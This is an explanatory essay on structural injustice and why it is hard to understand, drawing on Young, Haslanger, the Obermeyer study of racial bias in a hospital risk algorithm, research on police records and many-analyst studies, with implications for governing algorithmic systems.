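# Why structural injustice is hard for engineers and public administrators to understand, and what this means for governing algorithmic systems

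## What structural injustice is, and the claim that engineers and administrators cannot grasp it alone

Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that falls on a group because many actors follow accepted rules and norms under given material conditions, rather than because one person, firm or government commits a wrong. Common examples are homelessness in rich cities, sweatshop labour and health gaps between racial groups. The philosopher Iris Marion Young popularised the term in the 2000s, but the idea has a long history, which the political theorist Maeve McKeown recounts in her survey *Structural injustice* (2021). Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted the idea because software that scores, sorts or makes decisions about people learns from data shaped by an unequal society.

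Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim argued in *AI and Structural Injustice* (2022) that anyone who wants to anticipate how an AI system will affect people needs to understand structural injustice. In their view, even social scientists struggle to understand it, so nobody should expect engineering managers, computer scientists or public administrators to do so on their own. If Himmelreich and Lim are right, most of the people who build, buy and run these systems lack an understanding they need. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what that understanding involves.

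### Sandy and the flat she cannot rent

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) explained the concept through an invented tenant named Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. A developer buys her run-down building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move and looks for a home nearer work. Most homes around the mall are single-family houses, and the few flats cost too much. An agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job and puts her savings into a down payment on a car. She then learns that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords there typically require. She no longer has the money,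 and she and her children face homelessness.

Young thinks this is an injustice because it is neither Sandy's fault nor simply bad luck. Sandy holds a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules. Unlike a lightning strike, a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and no large non-profit investment in homes. Society causes the shortage through the ordinary working of building, lending, planning and land-use regulation, but no culprit can be identified. People who buy renovated flats in the city centre may well know that they are helping to push poorer renters out, but none of them can say that their purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

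Young uses "structure" to mean the rules and routines, the resources and the physical things (roads, rail lines, buildings) that people find already in place when they act. These put people in positions, such as tenant, owner or member of a zoning board, and each position opens some options and closes others. Structures persist only because people keep acting on them, often with results that nobody wanted. In her example, people who believe that suburbs are nicer than city centres move out, good schools and shops follow them, and the districts they leave lose resources and become more like what the movers feared. Sandy shares this belief, and people like her who act on it help to raise the price of the places she cannot afford.

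McKeown, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), questions the picture of a wrong without wrongdoers. She points out that Sandy's landlord has power over her because the state backs his right to sell the building, and that he has an interest in making money from the building. Sandy has an interest in changing the rules of the housing market, but right now she needs a good reference more. McKeown distinguishes "pure" structural injustice, which nobody foresees or could remedy, from the "avoidable" kind, which powerful agents could remedy but don't, and the "deliberate" kind, which they maintain because they profit from it. She counts homelessness as avoidable, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) classifies the injustices it finds in how researchers test AI systems the same way. The distinction matters for Himmelreich and Lim's claim because ignorance is a much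 better excuse for pure structural injustice than for the other two kinds.

### An explanation and a verdict

Himmelreich and Lim divide the concept of structural injustice into two components. One is a structural explanation, which attributes an outcome to people's positions and to rules, norms and material conditions, not to individual motives alone. The other is a theory of justice, which provides the standard for judging the outcome.

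The philosopher Sally Haslanger uses an example from Alan Garfinkel that shows what the first component adds. A teacher decides before an exam to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because she wrote the *best* final under a rule that allowed only one A. Writing an original and thoughtful final was not enough, since fifty such finals would still have produced a single A. Haslanger (2015) argues in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* that explanations of this sort are often more stable than a detailed personal history, because they still hold when the details change, and are more useful to anyone who wants to intervene. Similarly, Sandy spent her savings on a car, which explains why she, rather than a neighbour with more in the bank, cannot pay the deposit, but not why the city has so few decent flats that someone on a sales clerk's wage can rent, or why people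 keep ending up in her position.

The second component, the claim that the result is unjust, needs its own argument even when the causal account is correct. Jonathan Wolff, in another chapter of the Browne and McKeown volume, notes that a structure can harm people without doing them an injustice. When millions of shoppers move online, shopkeepers lose money, but it is debatable whether anyone has treated them unjustly. When villagers all burn fallen wood and pollute their own air, they suffer harm but no obvious injustice. Wolff thinks one plausible ground for calling a harm unjust is that the structure harms a group that is already disadvantaged. Under Young's later definition, structural injustice occurs when social processes systematically threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while widening the options of others. Wolff doubts the last condition, since people can suffer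 structural injustice without anyone gaining from it.

Himmelreich and Lim's own test is whether the people who live under an exercise of power could make sense of it and accept it. A society that persistently disadvantages people by race or gender would fail this test. In their examples, though, they mostly assume the injustice, as Young did with Sandy. The difficulty they raise for engineers and administrators is in explaining it.

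### The hospital algorithm

Their main example comes from American hospitals, which run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose candidates. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, objective and scores of one widely used product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

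The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Spending was its target variable (the quantity developers train a model to predict) and served as a proxy for medical need, which is harder to measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues then checked calibration. A risk score R is calibrated across race for some outcome Y if Black and White patients with the same score have the same Y on average:

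E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The equation roughly holds when Y is cost. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995; in the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this measure the product was fair and worked as designed. But the equation fails badly when Y is health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and at any given score they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

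A gap in spending explains how both results can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year ($1,144 less when the specific illnesses are also held constant). A group that costs less at each level of illness has to be sicker to reach any given cost. A model that predicts cost accurately must therefore understate that group's need, and a more accurate cost model would not have helped Black patients.

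Two figures from this study are widely quoted and often misread. The abstract states that a remedy would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5%". According to the body of the paper, these percentages are the Black share of the patients whom the software identified automatically, those above the 97th percentile. The actual share was 17.7 per cent. The 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation in which the researchers compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two at the margin were equally ill. Himmelreich and Lim instead took the figures to mean that only 17.7 per cent of Black patients received help and more than 46 per cent should have.

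Black patients make up about 12 per cent of the sample, so a 17.7 per cent share of the places in the top 3 per cent means that roughly one Black patient in twenty-two is identified automatically, while a 46.5 per cent share means roughly one in nine. Doctors and eligibility rules also affect who enrols after identification, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. The disparity is still severe, and the manufacturer found it again in its own national data on nearly 3.7 million patients.

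### Why less money goes to equally sick patients

The calibration test shows that spending differs, but not why. Structural explanation addresses that question. Himmelreich and Lim sort the candidate explanations into three types.

Widespread stereotypes and habits of thought about how Black people live, or about their genes, can lead doctors and nurses to respond less to Black patients' needs, even if they are not conscious racists. Himmelreich and Lim still count this explanation as structural because, although it works through individuals, they share these stereotypes and habits with the society around them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite some of the firmest evidence in this area, a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary-care provider. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the provider was Black.

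In many parts of the United States, White patients also live closer to medical resources, and longer trips take more time and money. Everyone in the 2019 sample had insurance, so the price of insurance cannot be the whole explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues note that poorer patients with insurance still face transport problems and the competing demands of jobs and child care.

The last family is trust. Black Americans trust the medical system less than other groups do, and people who distrust doctors may see them less often. The cause of this distrust is disputed. A common explanation is the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades, and Obermeyer and colleagues mention research that traces distrust to the revelations about it. Himmelreich and Lim reply that too few Black Americans know of the study for it to explain the distrust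 directly. They point instead to prevailing narratives and expectations about medicine.

These explanations don't exclude one another, and Himmelreich and Lim list several more, including socioeconomic status and norms of masculinity. Nobody has said how much of the $1,801 each explains. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. That pattern suggests late or missing routine care, but all three kinds of explanation would predict this, so it does little to separate them.

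*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the developers' error to a lack of knowledge. It suggests that data scientists may not have realized how much unequal access to care would affect a cost-based proxy, compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, not a finding about what anyone at the company knew. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients with equal needs. The relevant knowledge therefore existed, but either it did not reach the people who chose the target variable or it did not change their choice.

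### The argument, step by step

Himmelreich and Lim state their claim about engineers and administrators in a few sentences, at the end of a discussion of how social structure enters AI systems. The version below includes the steps they leave implicit.

1. Anyone who seeks to anticipate and analyse the impacts of an AI system needs to understand structural injustice.
2. Structural injustice is hard to understand, so hard that even social scientists struggle to capture it.
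3. Engineering managers, computer scientists and public administrators are no better equipped for this than social scientists. (Implicit.)
4. So nobody can expect them to succeed on their own.
5. They are among the people who have to anticipate the impacts of AI systems. (Implicit.)
6. So the governance of AI has an important problem: people whose work requires this understanding will often lack it.

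The argument depends most on its first premise, and the hospital case offers evidence both for and against it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the injustice, measured it, and traced it to the target variable without settling which family of explanations was correct. They also showed that changing the target reduces the bias. Diagnosis therefore did not require a full structural explanation. But the product they diagnosed was already in use across the country. To anticipate the problem, someone would have had to suspect beforehand that the relationship between spending and illness differed by race, which is a modest piece of structural knowledge.

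To support the second premise, Himmelreich and Lim cite work on economic theories of home mortgages. They write that these theories hide and entrench structural injustice, but one case is weak support for a claim about social scientists in general. They also grant that some effects are easy to foresee. For example, if police put automatic number-plate readers on main roads in areas where Black Americans are more likely to live, Black drivers will bear more of the false matches. They write that "most are not" that easy to foresee, but they give no count.

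The third premise is perhaps the least secure, though it looks safe. Social scientists mostly struggle with general explanations, such as why a racial gap exists and what sustains it. An official who has run a housing office for fifteen years faces a narrower task and may know things about deposits and waiting lists that no theory of housing markets contains. The premise holds only if the knowledge needed is the kind that social science training provides.

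Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge this gap in a footnote and leave two questions open. The first is what knowledge a person needs to grasp structural injustice. Social-scientific theories might convey it, though it would remain to be said which ones, or it might be impossible to quantify or formalise. The second is how anyone can obtain this knowledge. Some people may have better access to it because of their social position or role.

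### How much there is to learn

The term "epistemic burden", from the philosophy of policymaking, helps keep these questions apart. Scheall, in *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers*, defines the epistemic burden of an objective as everything an actor must still learn to achieve it deliberately rather than by luck. This includes know-how as well as facts, and things the actor does not realise are missing. Scheall distinguishes the burden from the effort of learning, which depends on how the actor goes about it. His "policymakers" include the bureaucrats who implement and administer policy, so the term applies to a hospital regulator or a welfare office as well as a minister.

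An epistemic burden always depends on the person and the goal, and "understanding structural injustice" covers several goals. For the hospital, predicting next year's spending carried a light burden, because the claims data were available and the methods were standard. Checking whether equally ill patients get equal scores requires more: health records linked to scores, some knowledge of medicine, and a reason to break the results down by race. Explaining the $1,801 gap takes much more, and closing it would take knowledge of clinics, bus routes and distrust that perhaps no single person has. Himmelreich and Lim's conclusion is nearly certain for closing the gap but doubtful for checking the scores. The responses disagree about which of these goals governance requires engineers and administrators to reach.

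There are four views about how to handle the burden of understanding structural injustice. The first is that institutions should bring social scientists into the design and oversight of algorithmic systems, so that engineers and administrators no longer carry the burden alone. The second is that the people a system disadvantages know the structure best, and governance should draw on their knowledge. The third, more sceptical view is that measuring a system's effects on different groups can replace understanding the causes, as the hospital study seems to suggest. The fourth is that the knowledge will usually be missing whoever is involved, and governance should assign duties and set safeguards on that assumption.

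## Why structural causes are hard to establish, even for social scientists

All four views start from the premise that structural injustice is hard to understand. Himmelreich and Lim supported it with only one example, but better evidence exists. Researchers who look for structural causes face four obstacles: unjust conditions make the comparisons they rely on less clear, race and gender don't behave like ordinary causes, official records omit people needed for a fair comparison, and small disadvantages build up across institutions that keep separate records. Other researchers have tested how well social scientists explain and predict social outcomes in general, with discouraging results.

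### Which cases are alike

Fairness is commonly understood as treating like cases alike, but Himmelreich and Lim point out that injustice makes it hard to tell which cases are alike. Suppose an employer hires Emily and turns down Lakisha. If the two were equally qualified and race tipped the decision, the employer treated Lakisha unfairly. If Emily had better exam results, the employer can reply that the cases differed. But exam results depend on schooling, and Lakisha's school may have had less money because of where Black families live. Himmelreich and Lim hold that a difference between people should matter only to the degree that it would exist in a just society. Researchers have no data from a just society, so they cannot measure how much of the gap in exam results would remain in one.

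The two names come from an audit study. In this kind of experiment, researchers write and send out applications that match in everything except a signal of race or sex, so they know that the cases are alike. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, to which they randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more calls from employers.

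An audit study is limited as evidence about structural causes because it measures only how employers respond to two equal CVs. It cannot explain why fewer Black applicants might have such a CV, or why some people never hear about the vacancy. Employers may also infer class as well as race from a name, so changing the name may vary both at once. Himmelreich and Lim, who use the example, call the methodology controversial. The study is still good evidence that employers discriminate, and the dispute is mostly about how much of racial disadvantage this kind of discrimination explains.

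### Race and gender as causes

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Medical researchers can make this comparison by giving a drug to randomly chosen patients and not to others. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), researchers can't assign or directly change a person's race, so they need a further step of inference to get from experimental results to causal conclusions about discrimination.

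Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than a missing experiment. Their target is the causal diagram, in which researchers draw variables as points and causes as arrows. The standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one arrow from sex to admission and a second path that runs from sex through choice of department to admission. In equations, where S is sex, D is department and A is admission:

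D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Pearl treats the direct arrow as discrimination. To isolate it, an analyst fixes the department, changes only the sex on the application form and compares the results. The calculation relies on an assumption, which causal modellers call modularity, that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so an analyst can alter one without changing the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and race are modular. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. Similarly, owning a building that others rent is part of what it is to be a landlord, like Sandy's, rather than an effect of being one. If the subjects that women study, and the standing of those subjects, are likewise part of women's social position, then an analyst who "controls for" department removes part of what is being studied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann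 think the same mistake affects talk of proxies, statistical adjustment for traits associated with race, and most interpretations of the classic audit study.

They propose first diagramming what makes up a social category, then arguing about which practices wrong the people in it. An auditor could then ask a better question, but it isn't clear that they could answer it with a number.

Quantitative researchers have found ways to study racial discrimination without imagining a change in one person's race. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, imagine replacing the civilian in a police encounter with someone from another racial group who behaves the same way in the same place, but has the skin tone, dialect and clothing associated with that group. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*,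 study the effect of perceived race. For example, prosecutors read a police report before they decide whether to charge someone, and a researcher could in principle change the word "white" to "Black" in the report.

Both moves yield a clear question about how an official reacts to the person in front of him or to the words on a page. I think they answer the objection that race cannot be a cause at all. They don't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's other objection, that researchers still have to decide what belongs to race before they can say what to hold constant, and this decision is partly moral.

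### People missing from the records

Much of what social scientists know about discrimination by officials comes from files that the officials wrote, and these can mislead. Suppose police see 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, that behave identically. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, 200 something trivial and 700 nothing of interest. Police stop everyone in the serious cases, but only members of B in the trivial ones.

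| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People police see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious cases stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in serious cases | 20 | 26 |
| Trivial cases stopped | 0 | 200 |
| Force used in trivial cases | 0 | 6 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 10.7% |
| Force per person seen | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Police used force on 32 members of group B and 20 members of group A. An analyst who has only the records of stops may still conclude that police are harsher on A, because they used force in 20 per cent of stops of A and 10.7 per cent of stops of B. The 200 trivial stops lower B's rate, while the 200 comparable members of A were not stopped and so are missing from the records.

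Better controls help only partly. If the records marked which cases were serious, the analyst could compare uses of force in those cases, 26 against 20, and find six of the twelve extra uses. The other six were against people whom police would not have stopped had they belonged to A, and the records contain no trivial stops of A to compare them with.

Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let r_A and r_B be the rates of force per stop, and let ρ be the share of B's stops that police would not have made if the person had belonged to A. The extra force per stop of a member of B is then:

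(r_B − r_A) + ρ × r_A

In the example this is (0.107 − 0.200) + 0.667 × 0.200 = 0.04, or 12 uses of force in 300 stops. With members of A, 200 of those stops would never have happened, and the other 100 would have led to 20 uses of force, which is the right figure for comparison. The simple comparison uses 60, because it assumes that all 300 stops would have gone ahead and led to force 20 per cent of the time. But ρ doesn't appear in the records either, and Knox and colleagues show that police records alone are compatible with almost any value of it.

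They applied the method to roughly five million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had found racial bias in lesser uses of force in the same data, but his method in effect set ρ at zero. For a more realistic value, Knox and colleagues drew on two earlier studies. One had compared stops with the previous year's arrests, and its estimates imply that differences in arrest rates could not account for 32 per cent of the stops of Black civilians. The other had found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8 per cent of the time for white suspects and 2.5 per cent for Black suspects in similar situations. If discriminatory stops never turned up evidence and the other stops of Black suspects did so at the white rate, then 34 per cent of the stops of Black suspects were discriminatory. If some discriminatory stops did turn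 up evidence, the share was higher.

The correction greatly increases the estimates of bias. Police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in the period. The simple method implies that about 10 per cent of these uses of force would not have happened to white civilians, while the corrected method implies 39 per cent. For handcuffing, the estimated number of Black and Hispanic civilians affected by bias rises from about 10,000 to about 56,000. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported that a coding error had set ρ at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table of results for Black civilians, which changes those figures slightly but not the conclusions.

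The 39 per cent estimate depends on four assumptions. The first three are that police record every use of force, never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass, and are at least as likely to use force in the serious cases as in the discretionary ones. The fourth, and most demanding, is that police meet civilians of different races in situations that are objectively no different, once the analyst has accounted for place, time and the other recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues concede that nobody can test this last assumption without data on people whom police didn't stop. Their general warning is more reliable than their estimate because it doesn't depend on any particular value of ρ.

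In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) accept the warning but prefer to compare the risk of force across everyone police see. They take the ratio of B's rate of force per stop to A's and multiply it by a correction factor, which is the ratio of B to A among people stopped divided by the ratio of B to A among people seen. In the invented example, 0.53 times 3 gives about 1.6, the true ratio of 32 to 20. For New York, they estimate that the simple method may understate the effect of race tenfold or more. They also prove that the effect among people stopped can point in the opposite direction from the effect among everyone police see, so even a correct answer to Knox and colleagues' question could mislead a reader who applied it to everyone police see. But their measure requires knowing whom police see, and the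 population and police-contact surveys they use don't record that.

Neither method identifies the causes that Young would call structural. Knox and colleagues hold fixed the place and time of each encounter, and they caution that this obscures the effect of decisions such as sending more officers to communities of colour. Members of the public also influence whom the police stop. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) combines records of New York stops with emergency calls from 2018 to 2020, and about 62 per cent of the 34,009 stops began with a call. An analysis that starts when an officer first sees a civilian leaves out the caller's decision to contact the police.

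Officials also decide what to write down about the people they do record. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) recounts how investigative journalists showed in late 2015 that Texas police were recording Hispanic drivers as white. Within weeks, the share of drivers with Hispanic surnames whom officers listed as white fell sharply. Any comparison of how police treated white and Hispanic drivers that relied on the race recorded in the older data therefore counted some Hispanic drivers as white.

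Experts do make these mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Johnson and colleagues looked only at people whom police had fatally shot, found that most were white, and concluded that there was no bias against minorities. That conclusion follows only if police encounter white and minority civilians in equal numbers. The study was later retracted, according to Mummolo's CV (2024).

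Better data could remedy some of this ignorance. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to count every passing car, stopped or not, and linking number plates to police files. An agency could choose to collect this data, which would let researchers estimate the overall effect of a driver's race without guessing at ρ.

### Small disadvantages across many institutions

Himmelreich and Lim note that the hospital algorithm alone might make little difference to a patient's health, since some patients can speak up for themselves and others find treatment elsewhere. But they argue that such small disadvantages add up, and that missing preventive care leads to further disadvantage later. This accumulation worsens injustice and makes it hard to trace.

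Small disadvantages can add up to a large one even when each is hard to detect. Suppose getting a good job requires clearing five hurdles, such as a school place, an exam and an interview, and that 50 per cent of group A clear each hurdle but only 47.5 per cent of group B do. An auditor who examined 500 people from each group at any one hurdle would usually find no statistically significant gap, so five honest auditors, one at each hurdle, could all find nothing wrong. Yet the chance of clearing all five is 3.1 per cent for A and 2.4 per cent for B, a shortfall of almost a quarter.

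Gaebler and colleagues dispute Knox and colleagues' pessimism about official records. They show that researchers can estimate whether prosecutors discriminate when deciding on charges, even if the police discriminated when making the arrests. The method works if, for the people arrested, the researcher can see everything relevant that the prosecutor saw, so that two people with equivalent files differ only in perceived race. They apply it to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. This condition may nearly hold where prosecutors work from standard reports, so the method is a real advance on treating all such records as useless.

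But the method can detect discrimination only by prosecutors. Suppose the invented police force arrests everyone it stops, and prosecutors charge all serious cases and half the trivial ones, whatever the person's race. They will charge 100 members of A and 200 members of B, although the two groups behaved identically. A study of charging decisions would still correctly find that prosecutors did not discriminate. If an employer then turned away applicants with charges against them, a study of the employer might find no discrimination either.

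Following people through the whole chain requires data that can be linked across its stages, and such data are seldom available. In slides on policing research, Knox and Mummolo complain that researchers study whichever stage they have data for, using conflicting methods and assumptions. They think this makes it "virtually impossible" to accumulate knowledge.

Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the causes that triggered a disadvantage from the causes that maintain it. Slavery and legal segregation helped to produce today's racial gaps in the United States, but something else must maintain them now, such as poverty or present-day norms. Even a correct account of how a gap began may therefore not help an official close it.

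### How social scientists did when tested

Findings from the New York data can also depend heavily on the analyst's choices. When Knox and colleagues repeated Fryer's analysis of the use of batons and pepper spray, they found that his procedure dropped every encounter in which police had used only milder force, which removed 99.8 per cent of all uses of force from the comparison. They thought this step inadvisable and changed it. Several large projects have since measured how common such differences between analysts are, though none set out to test explanations of structural injustice.

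In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of researchers the same data and asked them to test the same claim, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from a long-running international survey and covered 31 countries. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody had a reason to look for a striking finding. The teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9 per cent were significantly positive.

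The teams' conclusions also varied. They reached 89 in all, because some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. In 54 the teams rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues then coded 107 features of the teams and their analyses, from the choice of variables to the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, but these features left more than 95 per cent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

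This question was roughly the kind that structural explanations raise, since it involved broad concepts and was studied with survey data rather than an experiment. But it was only one question, and it is notoriously contested. "Reject" often meant only that a team had found no clear effect, so the teams disagreed less than the labels suggest. The study gives more reason to distrust any single analysis of such data than to conclude that social scientists cannot find structural causes.

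Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, published in *Nature* as *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse the original data for each claim, producing 504 reanalyses in total. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations (Cohen's d) of the original, and 57 per cent found one within 0.20.

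There was much more agreement on the conclusions. In 74 per cent of the reanalyses, the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24 per cent gave null or inconclusive results, and only 2 per cent showed an effect in the opposite direction. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half agreed with it for 80.

Reanalysts agreed unanimously on nearly half of the experimental studies but on fewer than a third of the observational ones. This is the result most relevant to structural injustice, because most evidence about structures is observational. The overall results may also overstate agreement, because Aczel and colleagues could include only studies with obtainable data, they excluded those whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce, and the reanalysts had read the original papers. On the other hand,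 some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, which would have reduced agreement. The project measured agreement, and analysts can agree on a wrong answer. It also tested claims one at a time, whereas an explanation of why Black patients receive less care has to combine several. If each claim has a 74 per cent chance of holding up under reanalysis, and the chances are independent, an explanation that depends on three claims has about a 40 per cent chance of holding up.

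In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues ran two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly changes over a year in several areas, including racial bias and bias about gender and careers. The first drew 86 teams and the second 120. On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as projecting the historical average, or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the area, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data.

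Structural explanations invoke attitudes such as racial and gender bias, so it matters that specialists generally could not predict how these would change. But when attitudes change slowly, it is hard for anyone to forecast them more accurately than by assuming they will stay the same. Somebody could understand why a prejudice persists and still be unable to predict its average level next March. An official who buys an algorithmic system needs to know what the system will change, and the tournaments didn't test predictions about the effects of any intervention.

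The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about individual people. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, most of them collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked for predictions of six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers scored the 160 valid submissions by:

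R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best models, many of them complex machine-learning systems, only slightly beat a simple one with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

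Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile these scores with the more than 750 articles that social scientists had published using the same data. The scientists may understand less than they thought, prediction may be a poor test of understanding, or their understanding may be correct but incomplete because it doesn't explain why lives are hard to predict. In a follow-up, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth. They argued in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, partly because important events happen after data collection ends or aren't recorded in the survey.

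The second reply is persuasive when applied to structural explanations. An account of the housing market explains why some people in Sandy's position will lose their homes, and it can be correct even if nobody can say which of them will. The low score for eviction is therefore weak evidence against structural knowledge, though much stronger evidence against confidence in software that scores families one by one. Salganik and colleagues advise that before adopting a complex model, policymakers check whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and whether it is more accurate than a simple model or an expert. Their results cover six outcomes in one study, and other settings may be more predictable.

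### Whether structural claims can be refuted

Some sceptics blame the theory rather than the data. Himmelreich and Lim report the charge that structural claims name no agents, institutions or mechanisms and amount to "causally free-flowing conjectures". Their own list of explanations for lower spending on Black patients illustrates the worry. If doctors' stereotypes turn out not to matter, the cause could still be distance, or distrust. Someone who can always propose another structural factor will never have to give up the claim that the cause is structural. Himmelreich and Lim count it as a strength that structural explanations unify problems that look very different, but a theory that broad may be compatible with any evidence.

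They reply briefly that structural explanations are standard in the social sciences and leave room for individuals, whose actions contribute to the outcome even though the structure is an essential part of the explanation. For details they refer to Haslanger and two other philosophers, Daniel Little and Valerie Soon. Little holds that a structural explanation must show how the structure works through individuals' choices. Soon distinguishes structural explanations that depend on psychology from those that claim not to. The sceptics' complaint about missing mechanisms applies mainly to the second kind.

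Haslanger's example of Larry and Lisa shows what a mechanism can look like. The couple are equally talented and have a baby. They cannot afford childcare, and men in their society earn more than women, so it makes sense for Lisa, rather than Larry, to give up paid work. Nobody is prejudiced or irrational. Couples who make this choice help keep women's earnings low, which gives later couples the same reason to make it. Each step involves identifiable people with ordinary motives, but the explanation is structural because the wage gap and the cost of childcare determine which choice is sensible.

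An explanation like this can also turn out to be false. Haslanger's account implies that fewer women in Lisa's position would leave work if childcare became cheap. If just as many left, that would count against her account of their choice. Likewise, a city could test whether a shortage of flats explains homelessness. If it does, paying Sandy's deposit will mostly change who ends up without a home, while building more flats will lower the number.

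Predictions about algorithmic systems can fail too, because knowing that data are biased doesn't settle which neighbourhoods a particular system will burden. Himmelreich and Lim observe that crime data reflect policing as well as crime, which suggests that software trained on such data will send too many officers to Black neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated several systems with crime records from Baltimore. When the researchers used all crime records, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were white. Two other systems, which map where past crimes cluster, mostly over-policed neighbourhoods that were not white. This evidence is limited to a simulation of one city.

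The sceptics' charge therefore holds against some structural claims but not others. The claim that distance lowers medical spending is easy to test, because researchers could open a clinic nearby and see whether spending rises. Himmelreich and Lim's explanation of distrust, which appeals to prevailing narratives about medicine, is more vulnerable to the charge. It is hard to see what evidence could count against that explanation until someone specifies which narratives these are, who believes them and what would change if people stopped believing them.

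## The view that social science should be brought into design and oversight

One response to this difficulty is to involve social scientists in design and oversight. Their work includes explaining structural injustice, which most engineers and procurement officers are not employed to do, although their explanations may be imperfect.

Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* that social scientists should help design and oversee foundation models, the large models trained on web data that companies adapt to many purposes. They point out that social scientists have long studied how new technologies disturb or reinforce existing power. Addressing this in a model requires understanding how it could happen, changing the model accordingly, and anticipating the model's effects in a particular use. AI researchers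 know how to change models. Davies and colleagues think social scientists are better suited to the other two tasks, although they need AI researchers to turn their findings into something measurable.

One of their examples is Wikipedia, which developers use to train nearly all large language models. Only 19 per cent of its biographies are about women. An engineer who noticed this might add more biographies of women. But social scientists who study the gap have found that it also affects how articles characterise women and where women appear in the encyclopedia's structure. Adding biographies would not correct either of these problems.

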